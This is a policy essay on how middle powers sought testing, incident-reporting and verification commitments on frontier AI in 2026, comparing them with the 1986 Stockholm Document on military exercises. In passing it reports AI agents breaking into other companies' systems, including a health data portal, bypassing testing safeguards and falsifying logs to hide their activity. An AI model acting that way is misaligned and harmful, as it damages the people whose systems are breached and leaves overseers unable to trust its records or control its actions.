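# Middle-power coalitions and verifiable commitments on frontier AI

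## Middle powers and the states that develop frontier AI

A middle power is a state with enough economic or diplomatic weight to shape international rules but not to set them alone. Canada, Australia and Norway are the usual examples. In AI politics, the term now covers nearly every sizeable country except the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build almost all of the most capable systems. In 2026, groups of middle powers began to ask both countries and their companies for safety testing, incident reports and outside checks. The most visible call came from Finland and Norway in September. How much such requests can achieve depends a good deal on who makes them and how unequal the two sides are.

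### What makes a middle power

The term "middle power" goes back to nineteenth-century Europe, where it described the countries lying between the great powers (Higgott, 2026). It has never had an agreed meaning. Scholars use it in at least three senses, and which countries qualify depends on the sense used.

The simplest way to identify middle powers is to rank states by economic and military capabilities and call the tier below the top one the middle. In *Rethinking ‘middle powers’ as a category of practice*, de Bhal (2023) examines a version by Gilley and O'Neil, who counted eight great powers (the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Japan and India) and looked for middle powers at roughly tenth to thirtieth place. De Bhal objects that the cut-offs are arbitrary, since a country that slips one place in the ranking does not become a different kind of country.

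Other scholars define middle powers by their foreign policy behaviour. In Jordaan's (2003) summary, Cooper, Higgott and Nossal held that middle powers can be recognised by their tendency to work through international institutions, build coalitions on single issues and seek compromise. De Bhal points out that it is difficult to name a state that does not routinely do these things. Higgott himself now considers the picture of middle powers as "good international citizens" overstated and out of date.

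The remaining approach defines a middle power by its position between larger ones. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Stuck in the Middle* uses a strict definition, in which a middle power has a lasting unequal relationship with a great power and no prospect of overturning that relationship. Australia, for example, cannot displace the United States, and it could not seriously challenge China on its own. Higgott places the "middle" where American and Chinese interests cross. States there often hedge, siding with one great power on some issues and with its rival on others to avoid depending wholly on either.

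Whether five hard cases count as middle powers depends on the definition chosen. Gilley and O'Neil rank Britain and France as great powers, but other authors count Britain as a middle power. The analyst Cliff Kupchan counts France as one, which Higgott finds "somewhat cavalier". The case for middle-power status is easier to make for AI. *Capability club*, a February 2026 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, counts Britain as an "AI middle power". It observes that even Britain's special relationship with Washington began to erode when the United States used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions.

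Unlike most other middle powers, France has a company, Mistral, that trains its own general-purpose models. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Mistral as increasingly reliant on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers. A French campus planned for 2028, with Mistral as its user, would hold about 500,000 advanced chips, and Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* lists Nvidia as the expected supplier. Mistral gives France expertise and a fallback, but France still depends on decisions made in Washington.

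India is almost the model case of a middle power defined by position, though it is too large to be one by resources. It cooperates with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean while buying Russian oil and negotiating with China over their border. The United Arab Emirates also qualifies by position, and Kupchan lists both countries among his "swing states". Hardware on a country's soil is a poor guide to its power. For example, the Emirati company G42 is to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi but will operate it in partnership with American companies.

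The European Union, which is not a state, is best treated as a standing coalition that can also pass binding law, a combination none of the looser groupings has. As a bloc it has the resources of a great power, and Brookings acknowledges that access to its market has changed how large American technology companies behave. Its members nevertheless compete over where computing centres will be built and who will pay for them. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, but the Union joined in June 2026.

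So the five are united by their dependence on companies that answer to another government, either for the best models or for the chips to train their own, rather than by size or diplomatic conduct. De Bhal argues that governments use the label "middle power" largely to set themselves above small states, and that its vagueness is part of its appeal. Similar caution applies to policy papers on AI, where a list of "AI middle powers" is often a list of the countries the author would like to see working together.

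### How concentrated the frontier is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a leading model drops out of the category once better ones appear. A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies develop such systems, today chiefly the United States and China.

Having an AI industry is not enough to put a country at the frontier. According to South Korean science ministry figures reported by Brookings, the country produced eight of the models that the research group Epoch AI listed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. That puts South Korea third, but Brookings judges its models not on par with the best American and Chinese ones. Such counts are imprecise. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for the same year, perhaps because the two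 tallies date from different months or apply different rules.

The most widely circulated figure concerns compute, the computing work used to train and run AI. According to ECFR, the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. The paper gives no source, but the figure very probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset matches the figure, with about 75% of total performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025.

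If so, the 90% figure needs several qualifications. Pilz and colleagues gathered their data from public sources and estimate that they captured only 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe the distribution between countries is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data for its own charts, warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. The dataset records where the machines are, but Pilz and colleagues note that this does not determine who uses them, since customers elsewhere can rent many of them over the internet.

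A newer estimate counts chips instead of known sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The combined share is a little over four-fifths, lower than the nine-tenths estimated from known sites, but the two methods measure different things, so the gap does not mean that compute has become less concentrated. If anything, the American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter relaying Epoch's data, puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, though that figure is tentative until it can be checked against the original.

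China's total is the least reliable part of these estimates. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of all Chinese compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A government that wants something from frontier AI developers therefore has to deal with a few companies as well as two states.

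Investment follows the same pattern. Private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Brookings adds that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. The same five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. In July 2026, the European Commission opened the tender for the European Union's flagship AI "gigafactories" programme, which offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract €20 billion more from private investors.

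China's models put it at the frontier, even though it looks like a distant second on these numbers. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Using Epoch's model database as of August 2026, Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The rest of the world has some chips and some good laboratories, but almost none of the largest training runs, which a safety agreement would have to cover.

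### Why the others have a stake

A model trained in California or Hangzhou is in use across the world within days, and its faults spread with it. Governments in the countries where harm occurs can regulate how people use the model at home or bar it from their market. They have no authority over how the developer trains it, what tests it must pass before anyone connects it to the internet, or whom the developer must tell when something goes wrong. Any such rules come from the developer's own government.

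In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers in many countries use to share models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google also had breaches during testing. These incidents came from developers' own agents and tests, over which foreign governments have no say. Another incident that year involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although Australia has no frontier developer to regulate.

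The other danger is losing access, which can happen faster. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The government also appears to have pressed OpenAI into temporarily limiting its newest model.

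Reducing one of these two dangers can increase the other. A country that fears misuse of a powerful model may welcome tight limits on access, but those limits may also leave its hospitals and banks without the best available defence. Winter-Levy describes foreign governments as afraid of missing the benefits while bearing the brunt of the harms. A middle power that asks only for restraint could end up with less access and no more safety, which is one reason requests for information and testing are more appealing than requests for a halt.

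### Carney's speech and its second life

Many writers on this subject now use language from a speech that was hardly about AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when, as DW reported, President Trump had repeatedly spoken of making Canada the 51st American state. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition". He argued that great powers had begun to use trade, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that countries like Canada should stop pretending that the old rules still protected them.

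Carney borrowed his central image from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who described a greengrocer who helps to keep the Communist system going by putting its slogan in his window without believing it. Carney argued that middle powers had done the same. He also argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a dominant state does so from weakness and competes with its peers to be the most accommodating. He summarized the risk in a line that others have repeated since, "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." His remedy was what he called variable geometry, in which middle powers form different coalitions for different issues, each among states with enough in common to act.

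Carney devoted one sentence to AI, saying that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not be forced to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. He called the approach "value-based realism", a phrase he credited to Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, who was in the audience. Eight months later, Finland was one of the two countries behind the September call.

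The speech describes a dependence that can turn into coercion, and few fields have a dependence as lopsided as AI's, so AI writers seized on it. But they have drawn two different programmes from it. ECFR wanted middle powers to pool money, chips and researchers to build their own models. It advised them to leave regulation for later, arguing that most of these governments were uninterested in it and cared more about innovation.

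In June 2026, a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa discussed a middle-power coalition that would set AI safety guardrails, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Most participants came from AI policy organisations with government ties. One policy adviser complained that Carney's speech had seen little meaningful follow-up, and thought "nothing would happen" if he called for a pause in AI development. The adviser said Canada did not yet have the leverage to make such a demand. Another speaker, who had recently been in California, said worried staff at the leading companies wanted middle powers to step forward because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith.

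That same week, according to BetaKit, Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 summit in France that the United States could lead an AI coalition. This need not contradict his Davos speech, which Higgott reads as a case for depending less on America, not for forming a bloc against it. Still, it shows how unsettled relations are between the states that want safeguards and the United States, which is best placed to grant them. Carney gave middle powers a reason to work together, but he did not say what they should ask for or why Washington and Beijing should agree.

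## Declarations, confidence-building measures and verifiable commitments

Middle powers can ask for three kinds of promise. A declaration states shared aims or principles. A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or contact that makes states less likely to misread each other, without limiting what they may build. A verifiable commitment is a promise specific enough that others can gather evidence of whether its maker keeps it.

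A text's official title doesn't reliably show whether it is a declaration, a confidence-building measure or a verifiable commitment, because diplomats use words like "accord" and "compact" loosely. Four questions are a better guide: whom the promise binds, what act it promises that an outsider could observe, who may check, and what happens after a breach. These questions apply to a treaty, a company's pledge, or a call such as the one Finland and Norway issued in September 2026 or the Paris text that followed in November.

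A promise can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A treaty may legally bind a state but contain only a duty to "promote" safety, which is too vague for anyone to show a breach. A company may make a concrete promise but let no one in to check whether it is kept. These categories can also overlap. "Confidence-building" describes what a promise is about, while "verifiable" describes whether others can check it, so a promise to give notice of something can be both.

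### The New Delhi declaration

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, which ended with the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On Air, 2026), from India's public broadcaster, reported on 21 February that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, later put the total at 91. Both totals include organisations, so the number of countries is lower. The United States and China endorsed the declaration, according to Fortune (2026).

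CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that the declaration sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, which the organisers called "Chakras". The preamble, which NewsX reprinted, opens with a Sanskrit maxim about welfare and happiness for all and states that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. Other passages cover international cooperation, trustworthy systems and respect for national sovereignty.

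The declaration scores close to zero on the four questions. It is not legally binding. Its principles are so broad that governments could endorse it in good faith whether their companies publish every safety test or none. No one has a right to check compliance, and it is hard to say what would count as a breach or what would follow one.

The text still has some value, because both frontier states endorsed it and other governments can quote it back to them. But its thin content probably helped it win broad support, since governments can easily endorse a text that requires nothing of them. Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and reported mixed feelings among people who had hoped the summit would give middle powers a way to shape the technology. India's IT minister called the summit a grand success, citing more than $250 billion in infrastructure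 commitments.

### The US-China incident channel

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and China's president agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese negotiators met in New York on 20 September. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI "incidents" that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

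Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and the White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name is little guide to which systems the talks cover. The announcement gave no date for the channel to open and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

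The channel is a confidence-building measure in the strict sense, since it involves sharing information and places no limits on either government. The two governments intend to use it to warn each other promptly after a serious incident. Only the government due to receive a warning could judge whether it had arrived when it should have. Without an agreed definition of "serious", even that government would struggle to tell whether the absence of a warning meant that no serious incident had occurred or that the other government had broken its promise. Neither government has announced any consequence for failing to warn.

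Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover different incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These two thresholds would produce very different numbers of warnings. Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents to them.

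On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, covered a speech in which Bessent said the United States and China were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

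Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This promise would go further than an exchange of warnings, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the two leaders put nothing about it in writing. The Chinese account was less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control.

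None of these accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describes a formal session of the AI dialogue, so as of late November 2026 the channel is best treated as announced but not yet shown to be working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A working communication channel between governments would still be valuable. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign power company's network on its own initiative, the country affected may see exactly what it would see in an attack by a government. An early call could prevent retaliation even if nobody had verified anything.

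### What the Stockholm Document required

Cold War Europe had a similar problem when either alliance held large military exercises, because the other had to judge whether the troops were practising or preparing to invade. In September 1986, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and 32 other European states agreed on rules to make such exercises easier to interpret. The agreement, the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), is a confidence-building measure by name. It is also a verifiable commitment, because it specifies what each state must do and allows the others to inspect whether it has done so.

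A state had to notify all the others in writing at least 42 days before a land exercise involving 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, if these formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments. The same thresholds applied to troop transfers. The threshold for amphibious landings and parachute drops was 3,000 troops. Each notice followed a fixed form that covered the purpose, dates and area of the exercise and the numbers of troops, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters. If commanders called an exercise without warning their own troops, the state had to give notice when the exercise began.

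The host also had to invite observers from every participating state once an exercise reached 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and parachute drops. (The OSCE copy prints 7,000 instead of 17,000, very probably by mistake, since the duty covered only exercises already large enough to require notice.) Every November, states exchanged calendars of the next year's exercises. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had also announced it a year before that. These rules constrained the timing of exercises but did not require states to reduce their troops or weapons.

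Any state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The other government had to agree within 24 hours. Up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request. They had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground, in the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The host could dispute the reasons for the inspection, but could not use the dispute to delay it.

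No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Inspectors had no access to defence installations, naval vessels, military vehicles or other sensitive points, though states agreed to keep restricted areas as few and as small as possible. The annual limit created a loophole, because a state's allies could use up its three inspections with friendly visits. A statement annexed to the document, presumably written with this in mind, reaffirms every state's right to join alliances or stay neutral and says that none will use that right to get around the inspection system.

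The Stockholm rules were weakest on breaches. The document was "politically binding", meaning it was not a treaty, and it set no penalty. A state could demand clarification, and inspectors had to send their report to all participating states. A government that hid a large exercise therefore risked exposure to the 34 others, but no other defined consequence. The rules drew their strength from precise thresholds and the right to inspect, and little from legal force.

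### From notice to inspection

Inspection came late in the process. The Helsinki Final Act, which the same group of states had signed in 1975, gave no right of inspection. It asked for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but states could give notice of other major troop movements "at their own discretion". On Soviet territory, the rules applied only within 250 kilometres of the country's European borders.

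At a follow-up meeting in Madrid, which ended in 1983, the states agreed to hold a new conference, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. The measures negotiated there had to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and had to cover the whole of Europe as far as the Urals. This mandate mattered because it committed every state to some form of verification before they negotiated any thresholds.

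The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, and NATO members proposed on-site inspection within a week. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a largely declaratory result, and the two sides spent the first eighteen months arguing over the conference's purpose. A meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev in Geneva in late 1985 gave the talks political impetus, but a substantial agreement looked possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow signalled that it would accept inspection. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September, the official deadline, and finished three days later. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the result the first arms control agreement since SALT II, the American-Soviet treaty on nuclear weapons.

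The neutral and non-aligned states, among them Sweden, Finland, Austria, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, are the closest counterparts in this case to today's middle powers. Sweden hosted the conference, and its prime minister, Olof Palme, addressed the opening. Because the conference decided by consensus, any neutral state could block a text. The final rules also gave rights to individual states rather than to the alliances, so Finland could receive notice of a Soviet exercise, send observers and demand an inspection on its own authority. Neutral states had the same duties as the others, including announcing their own large exercises.

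The State Department's history attributes the breakthrough on inspection to the Soviet change of position. It mentions no neutral mediation, so it does not support the claim that the neutral states brokered the compromise, although an American official account may well understate the part that others played. It is safer to conclude that Moscow's decision made inspection possible, and that the neutral states provided a place to negotiate and secured equal rights in the result.

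### Why AI is harder to observe

Thirteen thousand soldiers in the field are difficult to hide because they fill roads, burn fuel and show up in satellite images. Satellites are one of the "national technical means" (ways a state gathers evidence without the other side's consent) that the Stockholm Document accepted as part of monitoring. An inspector who suspected an unannounced exercise knew roughly where to go and what to count.

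Most frontier AI work is hard to observe from outside. A satellite photo of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also use a finished model internally for months without selling it, and outsiders may see no sign of this. There is also no agreed measure of a model's danger that can be compared across developers the way troop counts can be compared across armies. Developers measure their models' abilities with tests that differ between companies and change from year to year.

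Timing is another difference. Armies plan exercises, so they can reasonably give 42 days' notice, but an incident channel can only deliver warnings after an accident, when the company involved may still be working out what happened. Developers also plan training runs, so a state could in principle announce a large one in advance, though neither the American nor the Chinese government has described such an arrangement.

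Even a company's records may be unreliable. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. Anyone inspecting an AI company would therefore need evidence that could not have been altered by the system being examined.

The exception is an incident with a foreign victim. Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal. A government with that sort of evidence does not need to rely on the developer's word, because it can compare its own records with any warning it received, or note that it received none. A duty to warn the affected state about such incidents would be much easier to check than a duty to report everything that goes wrong inside a laboratory.

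### Promises by states and promises by companies

The governments that made promises at Stockholm also commanded the armies involved, whereas AI systems mostly belong to companies. A government can promise that its companies will test models or report incidents, but it needs a law, a contract or considerable influence to make them do it. A company can make the same promise directly, but usually to its own government or the public, and a foreign ministry has no obvious standing to complain if the company breaks it.

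The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a promise by companies. Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although their companies are among the five that own most of the world's AI compute.

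The one-page text describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor what their models can do, particularly in cyber, biological and chemical matters, and make sure the models do not break into technical systems. An internal team checks whether those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

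Outsiders could check some of this, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, and the accord goes further than New Delhi in naming an act they could check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, which seems to leave each company free to choose both. The auditor reports to the company's own board, whereas Stockholm's inspectors reported to every participating state. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

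The accord could become stronger. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open whether laws or regulations will later include its measures. If that happened, the American government could promise other states something definite, such as that every frontier developer under its jurisdiction has an outside auditor. Until then, middle powers that rely on the accord depend on six companies, none of them Chinese, to comply voluntarily.

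### Whether confidence-building leads to verification

Supporters of confidence-building hope that states which get used to exchanging small pieces of information will later accept outside checks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes badly wrong. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for further cooperation.

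The European record gives this view some support. Between 1975 and 1986, the threshold for notice fell from 25,000 troops to 13,000, the notice period doubled, and inspection followed. After Stockholm, all 35 states opened talks in Vienna in March 1989 on further confidence-building measures, while the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began a separate negotiation that led to a treaty limiting their conventional forces. The neutral states had no seat in the second negotiation, even though it concerned the armies around them. Middle powers that help to start a process with the United States and China could likewise be excluded once it turns to actual limits.

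But the fact that inspection followed the Helsinki notices does not mean that the notices caused it. States had issued them for years without anyone gaining a right to inspect. Inspection came because NATO kept asking for it, the Madrid mandate required verification, and the Soviet leadership changed its mind. The earlier measures helped by providing a forum and a text to improve on, but states still had to decide to accept inspection.

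The opposite worry is that confidence-building can replace verification. A government under pressure to accept checks can offer a hotline instead and claim to have dealt with the problem. This could have happened at Stockholm, where the Soviet side spent eighteen months pressing for a declaratory outcome. If NATO had settled for that, the conference would have produced an agreement in 1984 or 1985 that did not provide for inspectors.

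The objection that a hotline displaces verification is weaker against the US-China channel, because there is little sign in 2026 that anyone was prepared to offer verification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Refusing the channel would probably not have led to inspections.

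Middle powers face a different choice, because their requests are still open to negotiation. If they accept notice of incidents as a first step, they could find ten years later that nothing more has been agreed. Following the example of the Madrid mandate, they could guard against this by writing the requirement for verification into the text that starts the process, while the governments that want verification still have something to withhold.

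## What middle powers asked for in 2026

Middle powers produced three main texts on frontier AI between September and November 2026. Finland and Norway published a call on 21 September. France collected signatures from governments and companies on a text on 9 November. Britain proposed a compact on 30 November, but only its headings exist so far. All three cover independent testing and incident reports, but different parties make the promises in each, which affects whether anyone could detect a breach.

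### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The September call came together quickly, partly by text message. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recalled that Mark Carney replied within ten minutes to say Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) that Støre told Norwegian media he was responding to worries among people at the AI companies. He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the call as leaders were arriving in New York for their annual gathering at the United Nations.

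*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) briefly gives its reasons, including recent cases in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. It then makes three demands, the first to companies, the second to governments and regional organisations, and the third to the members of the United Nations.

The leaders want companies to adopt "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This is the most concrete demand, since an outsider could find out whether an independent evaluation took place. But it mentions no law, so a company could meet the "mandatory" requirement by making tests compulsory in its own rules. It also doesn't specify who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or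 has sufficient access. A developer could claim to have complied after giving a sympathetic consultancy access to a finished model for a week.

"Pre-deployment" testing happens before a company releases a model, but some of the accidents that prompted the call also happened before release, at an earlier stage. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the year's attacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all began during testing, so a duty to test before release would not have prevented them. Evaluators might have helped if they could have watched developers' security while the models were still being built and tested, but the call does not clearly ask for that.

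The second demand falls on governments, so the signatories could begin to meet it without the United States or China. They are to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Most signatories have no frontier developer to report on, but they can share evidence of harm at home, as Australia could after the breach of its health data portal. The leaders did not define a serious incident, so two governments could keep very different records and both comply. The call uses its strongest verb, "ensure", for the item that would cost the most, but it names no sum of money and no government that would provide it.

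The third demand, which attracted the headlines, was that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". This institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a stated duty begins. The only duty here would be to hold a meeting. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but governments could explore the idea for years without creating an institution. It is also unclear whether "enabling" verification means that the body would inspect anything itself or only help others to do so.

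Some press reports made the call sound tougher than it is. The word "binding" does not appear in the call, but The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as urging "binding safety measures", and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* referred to binding standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) was more accurate, explaining that the call is not an international regulation, specifies no thresholds and sets up neither an agency nor a testing regime. The leaders also did not ask for a slowdown, although, according to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for one days earlier.

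On the four questions, the call binds nobody, including its signatories. The only act it describes that outsiders could observe is independent evaluation, and it does not specify the evaluator. It sets no consequence for refusal, no deadline and no date for another meeting. Unlike the Madrid mandate of 1983, it does not require whatever follows to be verifiable. It mentions verification only as one function of a body that UN members might consider.

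The call still gives its supporters a phrase they can put into later resolutions, one that more than twenty leaders and the head of the UN have endorsed. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call on the day of its release and repeated its wording about an institution almost in full. A week earlier he had listed "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats. The UN's new scientific panel on AI published its first thematic brief on the same day as the call and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

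The sharpest criticism came from AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency, in a report carried by cash.ch, that politicians had misunderstood the problem because they were losing control of companies, not a technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but that the European Union and the American government could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and anti-hacking laws and by making developers liable. He said executives who faced prison or fines in the billions would soon change their behaviour.

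Spielkamp's argument is strong against the European Commission, which has laws to enforce and whose president signed the call, but weaker against Kenya or Moldova, whose prosecutors would struggle to reach an executive in San Francisco. Liability also works only after harm has occurred and someone has traced it to a developer, which is difficult if the developer does not share its logs. The two approaches are compatible, because a government needs incident reports and independent evaluations to bring a liability case.

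### Who signed in September

The first published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and both the president and the prime minister signed for Finland. The press release of the same day, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The extra country probably comes from counting Finland twice, though another government may have signed overnight.

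The text stayed open for other leaders to endorse, and the number of signatories later passed 30. The United States, China, Britain, Japan, India and France were not among the original signatories, and reports differ on whether France signed later.

Eleven of the first 20 countries are European, from Iceland to Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. None of the 20 is from Latin America, and Singapore is the only one from East or South-East Asia. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country on the list, which overlooks Kazakhstan and the Gulf states.

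The September call for evaluation was weakened by the absence of several of the middle powers best able to carry out evaluations or judge the results. Britain has an AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, Japan has a similar institute, and France has the AI developer Mistral. France and Britain each put forward their own initiative within ten weeks.

### The Paris Call

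President Macron's meeting on 9 November had about fifty participants, many of whom joined by video. The Élysée, the French president's office, listed leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain, as well as the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a Paraguayan report based on the Élysée's communiqué, names no representative of the European Union. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

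Six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Paris group was smaller than the September one, and France was the only member that had not signed then. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the discussion without signing. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews (2026).

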